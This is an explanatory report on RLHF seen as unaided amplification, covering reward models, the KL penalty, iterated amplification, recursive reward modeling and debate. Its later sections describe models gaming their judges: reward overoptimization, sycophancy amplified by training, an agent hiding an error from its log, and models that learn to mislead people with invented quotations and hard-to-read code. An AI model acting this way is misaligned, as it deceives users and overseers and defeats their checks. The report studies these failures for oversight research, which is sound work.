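# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as one-step amplification

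## How a model is trained on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People pick the better of two outputs for the same task. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Developers apply the method mostly to language models, where it helped turn systems that continued a text into assistants like ChatGPT. It is useful for teaching a model qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as what makes a summary good.

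In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person compares a model's outputs without help, seeing only those outputs and the task. Amplification gives that person help from models but keeps most of the same training process, so the report describes the ordinary process first.

### The loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and the person who compares its outputs is the *judge* (many studies say "labeler" or "rater"). Before the judge makes any comparisons, the policy has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and usually also to imitate example answers.

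*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes an easy example to follow. The policy began as a model that imitated the short summaries Reddit users write of their own posts. The researchers sampled several summaries of a post, some from the policy and some from other sources, and paid judges to pick the better one in each pair. Even on this simple task, the judges agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

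The picks then go into a *reward model*. This is a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it puts out a single number, the reward, for a given post and summary. Nobody tells it what the right number is. All it has to go on is who picked what, so it needs a rule that turns two rewards into a prediction about a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

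P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a reward of 2 and summary B a reward of 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge will pick A 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Only the difference between the rewards affects the prediction, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision). A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%.

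Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The training loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's pick. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B, so a surprising pick changes the rewards more than an expected one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. The formula predicts almost no mistakes when the gap in reward is large, but people sometimes slip even when the right choice is obvious. The paper therefore assumes that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which means the predicted chance that the judge picks the option with the higher reward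 never exceeds 95%.

The policy can then train without a person judging every output. It writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. This makes the method practical by reducing how much people have to judge. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, judges gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

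There is a catch, which is that the reward model has only seen a narrow range of outputs, and a policy in search of high scores will tend to wander out of that range. The standard remedy is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the penalized reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

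where x is the prompt, y the output, π(y|x) the probability that the policy produces y, and ρ(y|x) the probability that the starting model would have produced it. The number β sets how much drift costs. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write some summary, and β is 0.1 (the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles), the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 of reward. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and for that reason papers usually call this the KL penalty. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto one favourite output.

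The best policy under this reward, π(y|x), is exactly proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). If the starting model was equally likely to write either of the two earlier summaries, A with reward 2 and B with reward 1, then the best policy writes A 73% of the time when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often as B when β is 0.1. Choosing β therefore means deciding how far to trust the reward model, and the evidence is that trusting it too far makes the policy much worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties against an early version of their reward model. Judges liked the summaries more at first, then less, while the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

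Developers can repeat the loop by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's outputs and refitting the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, shortens the loop by skipping the separate reward model and adjusting the policy directly on the recorded pairs. Lambert describes it as a solution to the same optimization problem with fewer components. The judge's job is the same in both methods.

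### Why comparisons, and what they assume

An alternative is to train the model to imitate people demonstrating the task. One problem is that people can recognize some things they can't do. Christiano and colleagues were thinking of robots with many joints and bodies very unlike ours, which nobody knows how to steer by hand. They trained a simulated robot to do backflips using about an hour of human comparisons.

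People can write summaries for a model to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues see other problems with imitation training. It doesn't distinguish a serious departure from the example, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce all of its examples, including the bad ones. In their experiments, judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-only model ten times the size.

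Two things weaken that result a little. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, and length accounts for about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training in the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter models. The researchers also could not afford the fairest test, which was to spend the same effort on collecting high-quality demonstrations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that comparisons add something on top of imitation, but it leaves open whether an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing careful ones.

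Another alternative is to ask for a score out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. A comparison doesn't record how much better the better output was. Some developers ask for that too, on a scale from "slightly" to "much" better, though Lambert notes that they commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training the reward model.

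Training on human comparisons relies on an assumption about people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan from the AI company DeepMind, states it as Assumption 2: "For many tasks we want to solve, evaluation of outcomes is easier than ..." "Easier" here means requiring less labour, less effort or fewer insights. The paper draws an analogy with computational complexity theory, where checking a solution can take far less computation than finding one. If the assumption holds, a person can train a model to do what that person cannot. Demonstrations don't offer this, because the demonstrator has to know roughly the best way to do the task, and a model that follows the demonstrator typically won't end up much better at it.

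Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. To choose between "yes" and "no", a judge must work out the answer, which is the whole task. They suggest asking for an explanation along with the answer, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

The assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one seems right for a proof or a calculation with its steps written out. It seems less safe for an explanation that is fluent but wrong, because the judge has to spot the bad step. Even when judging is easier, it can still be too hard. Judging a long legal brief is surely easier than writing one, but most people would still do it badly. Training a reward model depends on people being able to judge the answers, which the assumption doesn't guarantee.

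### From video clips to chatbots

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings before 2017, but on much simpler problems. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to deep neural networks. Their judges compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and spent three to five seconds on each pair. Between half an hour and five hours of these comparisons was enough for the agents to learn most of the tasks without seeing the game's score.

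Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. For a simple stylistic task, continuing a story in vivid language, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons and was harder. Stiennon and colleagues got better summaries the next year, partly by staying in much closer contact with the people who judged them.

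*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 whose training method became the template for the industry. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts to train the model to imitate the example answers, 33,000 to train the reward model, and 31,000, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. Judges preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and they don't claim that it captures "human values" more broadly. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, was trained in nearly the same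 way.

### Where human comparisons stand now

In 2022 this loop was the main part of training a language model after pretraining, but it no longer is. In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece" of that later training. The piece that has grown fastest is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer.

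Two published recipes illustrate the shift. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then, in a small final stage, on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and reward models of general preference were used only in the final stage.

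Automatic checks don't work, though, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, observe that reliable checkers are hard to build for many realistic language tasks, and they see a growing reliance on RLHF as a result. They have some stake in saying so because they are proposing a new form of RLHF, but others describe the situation similarly. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, human feedback is still central to training, even though training now goes well beyond it and often includes artificial data that developers generate from written specifications. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they do it, which makes its exact share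 of training hard to determine. Models also replace human judges in much of this work, at far lower cost, although Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Human reactions can change a model's behavior considerably even when they are only one of several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's models are rewarded based on whether their answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written specification, and liked by users. An April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it withdrew the update within days.

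In the comparison loop, the policy can learn about answer quality only from what the judge can notice, beyond what the starting model already contained. The loop has no independent source of information about which answers are good, such as a program that checks arithmetic. Suppose two answers differ only in an error that no judge catches. Judges will split evenly between them, so the Bradley-Terry fit will give them equal rewards. By the formula for the best policy, the odds between the two answers will then stay exactly as they were in the starting model, and showing judges more such pairs will not make the error rarer.

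Ziegler and colleagues told the judges of their summaries to penalize inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate and is very quick to check, so some judges apparently went by whether a summary copied its source. The trained policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Judges preferred these summaries to the human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The researchers concluded that the judges had been evaluating something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

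## Ordinary human feedback as the case with no help

The judges who rewarded copied sentences had limited time and little information except the source text and the summaries. Ordinary RLHF always leaves the judge in this position, and it can be seen as the special case of amplification in which the judge gets no help.

### A report with forty claims

Suppose a model has written a report with 40 factual claims, 2 of them false, and a judge working without help has time to check 10. If she picks the 10 at random, she has about a 56% chance (30/40 × 29/39) of missing both false claims, so she finds at least one about 44% of the time.

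Now a second model reads the report first and flags claims that look doubtful. It flags each false claim with probability 0.8 and each true claim with probability 0.05. It misses both false claims only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so it flags at least one of them 96% of the time. The average report gets 3.5 flags, 1.6 on false claims and 1.9 on true ones. More than half of the flags are mistaken, but this does little harm because the judge uses them only to choose which claims to check, and she usually has time to check every flagged claim and about six others.

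Suppose instead that the helper flags claims regardless of whether they are true. The flagged claims are then another random sample. If the judge still checks 10 claims in all, her chance of finding a false one is 44%, the same as with no helper.

The help affects training through her picks. Suppose she compares this report with a similar one that has no false claims, and checks up to ten claims in each. If she finds a false claim, she picks the other report, and if she finds none, she tosses a coin. She picks the clean report 72% of the time when working alone and 98% of the time with the helper. She favours the clean report either way, and because training averages over many comparisons, even the weaker preference might be enough.

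But false claims can also make a report more interesting. Suppose that when she finds nothing wrong, she picks the report with the false claims 90% of the time. Working alone, she now picks the clean report 50% of the time (44%, plus a tenth of the remaining 56%), so training doesn't make the false claims rarer. With the helper, she still picks the clean report 96% of the time. In this example, help matters much more against attractive mistakes than against random noise.

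### Amplify^H(X)

The general form of this arrangement comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). H is a human expert, X is the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) is H and several copies of X working on a problem together. In the paper's version, H splits a question into subquestions, X answers each one, and H combines the answers. X then learns from Amplify^H(X) the same way it would otherwise have learned from H alone. The method is called *iterated* amplification because the improved X goes back into the team, which can then answer slightly harder questions.

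Four processes run in parallel during training:

1. The system draws a question Q. H asks a subquestion and X answers it. After a fixed number of such exchanges, H gives a final answer A, and the system stores the whole transcript.
2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict what H does, meaning both the subquestions and the final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place, and Amplify^H′(X) answers many more questions.
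4. X learns by supervised learning to give the team's answers directly, without any subquestions.

H′ predicts the person, and so saves human effort in much the same way as the reward model does in RLHF.

In the simplest task on which Christiano and colleagues tried this, the same shuffle repeatedly rearranges 64 items, and the goal is to find where a given item ends up after some number of shuffles. To find where item 5 is after 12 shuffles, H asks X where it is after 6. If X answers that it is in position 31, H asks where an item in position 31 goes after 6 more, and passes on the answer. H and X together can therefore handle 12 shuffles when X alone can handle only 6. H can work out 2 or 3 shuffles without X by looking up where a single shuffle sends each item. X therefore learns 2 and 3 shuffles from H alone, then 4 to 7 from H with X's help, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

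At the start of training, X answers at random, so its subanswers are useless, and the paper describes Amplify^H(X) as "essentially equivalent to H". This equivalence assumes that H notices the help is bad, because someone who trusted random answers would do worse than someone working alone. In the experiments, H answered "?" whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. A human judge needs a similar habit for the equivalence to hold.

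X learned to reproduce the team's answers, so without help it learns to imitate a person's answers, which is training on demonstrations rather than RLHF. To get RLHF, Amplify^H(X) has to judge outputs instead of producing them, and the reward model has to learn from those judgments. Christiano and colleagues left this version to future work but suspected that many important applications would need it. In this version, help affects training only through the judge's recorded choices. The Bradley-Terry formula, the KL penalty and the reinforcement learning algorithm can stay the same, so if the helper contributes nothing and the judge ignores it, the result is ordinary RLHF.

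### What the 2018 experiments tested

The imitation version was tested on five artificial tasks. A hand-written program took the place of H and split up the questions. The last column gives the number of times training called this program.

| Task | Question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after up to 63 shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones? | 6,000 |
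| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps lead from one point in a network to another? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to, over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed thousands or tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, so an expert would have to provide much less. Amplification took somewhat more training steps, and about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate its own answers to learn from. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced this work, describes the goal as matching ordinary supervised learning with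 less information.

The experiments are evidence that this kind of training can be stable. X learned from a team that kept changing because X was part of it, with no outside measure of success, and the process still converged on correct answers. Small errors do pass upward. At each level, the team was slightly less accurate than X was at the level below, because the team needs several correct subanswers at once. If two subanswers are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 96% of the time.

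The main gap in the experiments is that they didn't test whether people can do H's job. OpenAI said that using an actual human would introduce complications and that it hadn't done so yet. Instead, a program split each task in a known way, without mistakes. The paper's example of a realistic task is comparing two designs for a city's transit system, which it splits into usefulness, cost and risks, and then into smaller questions such as how the city should weigh immediate costs against distant ones. The paper suggests that this can work because the split needn't be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do even 10% better than one copy, X has something to learn from them. But some of the smaller questions require value judgments, and the shuffling task doesn't.

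Progress on this has been slow. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. That judgment may be a little strict, since *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) counts methods for summarizing long texts piece by piece as a use of the same idea.

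Developers now train models to hand parts of a task to other models. According to *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), most of this training stops at one level of delegation, although Recursive Agent Optimization goes further. The paper's own models learn to evaluate subtasks by comparing their evaluations with verified outcomes. Such experiments can show that models can learn to divide up work, but not that a person with this help judges better where no verified outcome exists.

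### Helpers trained by human feedback

A helper like the one in the forty-claim example could also be trained with RLHF. Leike and colleagues propose this in the research plan that introduced the assumption that judging is easier than doing, and they call it *recursive reward modeling*. The first agent, A1, learns from the feedback of an unaided person. A1 then helps the person judge the outputs of a second agent, A2. In general, agent A(k−1) helps the person judge the outputs of agent A(k).

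Their example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgment would be slow and expensive, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, follow the development of the characters and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and the assistants learn them from human feedback. The hard part seems to be the start, because someone checking whether a plot summary is faithful still has to read the novel, at least until the summarizer is trained.

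The scheme also needs the assistants' jobs to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks some aspect of the novel, training may push it in an arbitrary direction. It is unclear whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next. Leike and colleagues suggest using several assistants at once, or training assistants to look for one another's mistakes. If the errors stay bounded, they say, one could argue by induction that the whole series is safe, showing that the first agent is safe and that each safe agent leads to a safe successor. Ordinary RLHF is the first case, so the argument fails if unaided people can't train a trustworthy A1.

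*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight as a series of steps in which a trusted weak AI oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. The chance that every step succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 73%. Adding steps can make each one easier by narrowing the gap in ability between overseer and overseen, but it also adds more steps that can fail, so the best number of steps balances these two effects.

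### Counting the levels

An analogy from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes the difference between unaided and aided judging more exact. The paper compares training methods with classes of problems in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem takes. The analogy replaces the judge with a fast algorithm that answers yes or no, and the model with a machine of unlimited computing power.

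When the model proposes an output and the judge evaluates it, the pair can settle questions of the form

there is an x such that φ(x)

where x is the output and φ(x) means that the judge approves of it. Problems of this form make up the class NP. A standard example is finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, which can be very hard to find but is quick to check. Training on demonstrations corresponds to the class P, in which the judge has to find the answer without a proposal to check.

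One assistant adds a second part to the formula:

there is an x such that, for all y, φ(x, y)

Here y is something the assistant points out, such as a possible flaw, and φ(x, y) means that the output survives it. The formula has "for all y" even though the judge hears only one objection, because the analogy assumes a perfect assistant, which always raises the most damaging objection. If the output survives that one, it would survive all the others. In the forty-claim report, a perfect assistant would point to a false claim whenever there was one, and the judge would need to check only that claim.

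With 40 claims, a patient judge could check them all, so the helper only saves time. The helper is more useful when there are far more possible flaws than anyone could check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even an expert would need a very long time to verify it, but could quickly judge a few lines that a second model had flagged as a flaw.

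The analogy gives an upper limit on what help could achieve. The helper in the example misses both false claims 4% of the time, so a report that passes has survived a good search for flaws but might not survive every possible objection. Human judges also make mistakes that the algorithm in the analogy does not. Irving and colleagues say that these are only analogies, and that experiments are needed to find out whether the approach works with people.

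Researchers number the levels differently, which can be confusing. Irving and colleagues count demonstrations as step 0 and reinforcement learning from human judgments as step 1, because they count the number of times "there is" or "for all" appears in the formula. Leike and colleagues likewise start with an agent numbered 1. Counting the trained assistants behind the judge gives ordinary RLHF a depth of 0:

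| Depth | Help for the judge | Logical form | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (ordinary RLHF) | there is an x | NP |
| 1 | An assistant that unaided people trained | there is an x, for all y | Σ₂P |
| 2 | An assistant that aided people trained | there is an x, for all y, there is a z | Σ₃P |

RLHF is "one-step" in the sense that no trained assistant helps to train the next model. Repeating the loop with fresh comparisons doesn't add depth, because the judge still works alone. The shuffling task, by contrast, reaches a depth of 4. X learns the answers for 2 and 3 shuffles from H alone, then builds on them to learn 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63.

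### Imitation and approval

A model can learn from a person who has help in two ways. Under *imitation*, the person answers the question and the model learns to give the same answer. Under *approval*, the model answers, the person scores the answer, and the model learns to get high scores. Suppose the person, with help, would give answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and would never think of answer C but would rate it highest on seeing it. A model that imitates this person perfectly gives A and B in the same proportions, while a model that maximizes approval always gives C. That is an improvement if C is a better answer, but a problem if it only looks better. If the person has no help, imitation becomes training on demonstrations and approval becomes RLHF.

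Researchers on the AI Alignment Forum have discussed how much the difference between imitating a person and maximizing approval matters. William Saunders, posting as William_S (2019), argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that the two methods can do the same tasks in roughly the same way. The person whom the model imitates might sample many possible answers, ask of each one "How good is answer X to Y?", and give the one that scores best. With unlimited computation and perfect training, a model that imitates this person gives the same answer as a model that maximizes approval.

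Researchers Rohin Shah and Wei Dai objected that this wasn't imitation. Shah pointed out that Saunders's procedure is a simple form of reinforcement learning if one replaces the approval score with a video game score. Real imitation would mean collecting answers from the aided person and training on those. Dai added that the person might search only a little, perhaps out of concern for safety, and that a model imitating them should then copy the limited search. Saunders replied that he had in mind a person free to search as widely as they liked, and that it might be hard to limit the search without making the system less capable.

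Shah and Dai seem to be right about this, because the two methods agree only if the person searches through every possible answer, and nobody can do that. Dai also worried that long training on approval would eventually produce an answer that exploits a weakness in the aided judge. Saunders agreed but thought imitation had the same problem.

Christiano then said that he usually had reinforcement learning in mind for the training step, even though the 2018 experiments had used imitation. Shah asked why reinforcement learning was necessary, since its usual difficulty is working out which of many actions led to a reward, and here the reward comes straight after the answer. Christiano replied that the model still writes its answer one word at a time. In Shah's description of this process, the model's input at each point is the question and the answer so far, and its action is to add a word. Only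 the action that ends the answer earns a reward, which is the aided person's score. This is very close to how RLHF trains a language model, with the reward model scoring the finished text, so the method Christiano usually had in mind does reduce to RLHF when the judge has no help.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compared what imitation and approval would lead to after unlimited training. Imitation approaches a huge tree of people, each of whom answers questions by consulting other people. Approval produces a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model is trained to win a person's approval. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that the second tree is safe, because the models might learn to game the approval, but they might also produce ideas that no person would have come up with. Approval training can also produce the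 first tree if each answer is scored by how close it is to what the person would have done before seeing it. This removes the risk of answers that merely look good, but also the chance of answers better than the person's own.

The inventors of these proposals did not always agree on what "amplification" meant. Jan Leike has said that when his group developed recursive reward modeling, they took amplification to be something quite different, the imitation version. Their paper calls that version "imitating expert reasoning" and describes recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation.

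Christiano uses the term "iterated amplification" more broadly, for any scheme that combines a procedure for making an agent more capable with distillation, which uses the stronger result to train an efficient agent. He considers recursive reward modeling an example, and says Leike's group reached it mostly independently. When someone asked what wouldn't count as amplification, Christiano said that debate between models doesn't obviously fit, although he and Geoffrey Irving expected debate and amplification to either both work or both fail.

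The definition is so broad that calling RLHF amplification with no help is partly a matter of wording. The description is still useful because it treats the judge's help as a variable. Researchers can change what the judge sees, keep the rest of the training the same, and attribute any difference in the result to the help.

### Why RLHF came first

The connection is also historical. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He has said he expected the simple version to run into serious trouble, partly because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of what an AI does, and partly because a model might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct. He hoped amplification, among other techniques, would overcome such difficulties.

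But amplification also depends on learning from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He wanted to show that the basic method worked before building anything more complicated on top of it. He planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype by about the end of that year. He later judged that both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

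Critics say that this work did more harm than good. They argue that RLHF attracted money and competition to AI development by making language models more useful, and one compared the effect of ChatGPT to an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replies that RLHF was only modestly better than imitation at the time, and that others would have developed it soon anyway. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good the models had become.

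Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by training away whatever looks bad and leaving what only looks good. He accepts that some bad behavior looks fine, but thinks RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of such failures and study them.

His narrower claim, that RLHF would provide the groundwork for more complicated methods, has held up well. Developers have since used RLHF to train critic models that help judges find errors in code. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* presents its methods for aiding the judge as additions to RLHF for when outputs become too difficult for a person to evaluate alone. Whether the groundwork was worth the faster progress that the critics of RLHF describe also depends on how soon someone else would have done the same work.

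## What goes wrong when people judge alone

People judging alone go wrong for at least six reasons, and the help they need depends on the reason. The judge of the forty-claim report went wrong because she ran out of time, and a helper that flagged doubtful claims mostly solved that problem. The same helper would do little for a judge who couldn't tell whether a claim was true even after looking into it, or for one who preferred whichever report agreed with her.

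| Cause | Example | Help that targets it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is too long to check | A report makes 40 claims and the judge has time for 10 | Splitting the judgment into smaller questions |
| The judge lacks the knowledge | Someone with no medical training compares two diagnoses | A model's own answer, with evidence |
| The judge misses a flaw they could understand | A short program crashes when its input is empty | A critique that points to the flaw |
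| Agreement, length or a confident tone sways the judge | An answer repeats the judge's own mistake and wins | An argument for the other side |
| The judge can't see the evidence | An agent hides an error message, so its log looks clean | A helper that reads the full record |
| Judges differ in what they want | Some readers like short answers and others like long ones | None directly, since the judges may all have the facts right |

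The causes often occur together. Someone who doesn't know enough to check an answer can judge it by little except its length and how confident it sounds.

### Random and systematic errors

More data can make up for some of these errors but not for others. Suppose a careful judge would pick output A over output B with probability p, and a slip of attention then reverses the recorded pick with probability ε. The record shows A if the judge preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did:

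P(record shows A) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Subtracting one half from this gives (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). If ε is below one half, the first factor is positive, so whichever output the careful judge favors still wins most of the recorded comparisons. In the earlier example with rewards of 2 and 1, p was 73%. If judges make mistakes 20% of the time, A wins 64% of the time, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.57 instead of 1. It then takes about three times as many comparisons to be equally sure that A is better.

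Now suppose that judges are attentive but also like some feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as flattery. Write b(x) for the extra reward they give output x because of it. Their picks follow

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) + b(B) − r(A) − b(A)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r(x) + b(x) in place of r(x), so the reward model learns this sum. If B flatters the user and b(B) is 1.5, the learned rewards are 2 for A and 2.5 for B, and judges pick the worse output 62% of the time. Collecting ten times as many comparisons makes the estimates of these rewards more precise but doesn't remove b(x) from them.

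Training the policy can then turn a modest bias into a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for agreement with a user's false beliefs. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 10% of the time, and agreeing answers earn 0.5 more reward than answers that correct the user. By the formula for the best policy, agreement rises to 15% when β is 1 and to 94% when β is 0.1. If the starting model agreed only once in 10,000 answers, the same reward gap with β at 0.1 would raise agreement to just 1.5%, so a model that rarely agrees with the false belief before training is partly protected. Agreement can also increase when corrections earn more reward on average, if a few agreeing answers earn very high rewards. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favoring agreement were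 common.

Errors can also do lasting damage when the judge has no liking for flattery, if ε is above one half for some kind of output. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two kinds of action. The first is worth 1, and the judge always recognizes this. The second is worth 10, but the judge overlooks its value 60% of the time and rates it 0. The first kind therefore wins 60% of comparisons, although the judge's own ratings are higher on average for the second.

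*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how much label error a reward model can tolerate by reversing some of the labels in hh-rlhf, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. For a small model, randomly reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap in reward between the two answers. For a larger model, it took 33%. With 30% of labels reversed, the small model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly. These results roughly match the derivation's prediction that the gaps shrink but the order mostly stays the same.

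Reversing instead the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal. But that test seems harsher than ordinary carelessness. Judges probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but a careless judge gets only about half of those pairs wrong.

Wu also tested how aware people are of their own choices. Fifty participants compared pairs of answers and then explained their picks. Four times each, the page showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. This suggests that people have little basis for many of the picks they make in ordinary data collection, though it doesn't show that those picks are wrong, since nobody swaps the answers there.

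The participants agreed with the existing hh-rlhf labels only 56% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and all judges erred independently at the same rate, that error rate would be about one third, which is high but still below one half.

### Convincing wrong answers

The judges' error rate depends on the outputs they see, and training changes those outputs. A policy trained on human approval may come to make the errors that people are worst at catching.

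*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reading and programming. In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare the judges' accuracy on the model's outputs before and after RLHF.

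They trained the reading model in two ways, each with its own reward model. One reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments on the same kind of question, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

| Training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
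| Reading, task judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After the first kind of training, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two choices. That puts ε above one half, so these judgments would be harmful as training data.

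The judges tried at least as hard the second time. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). When Wen and colleagues instead trained models directly on correctness, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

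The judges' comments help explain how they were misled. The original reading model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to spot. The trained model argued consistently and invented quotations and statistics that sounded more relevant. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so judges gave up on reading it and relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its mistake was easier to catch because it was in a clearly separated function.

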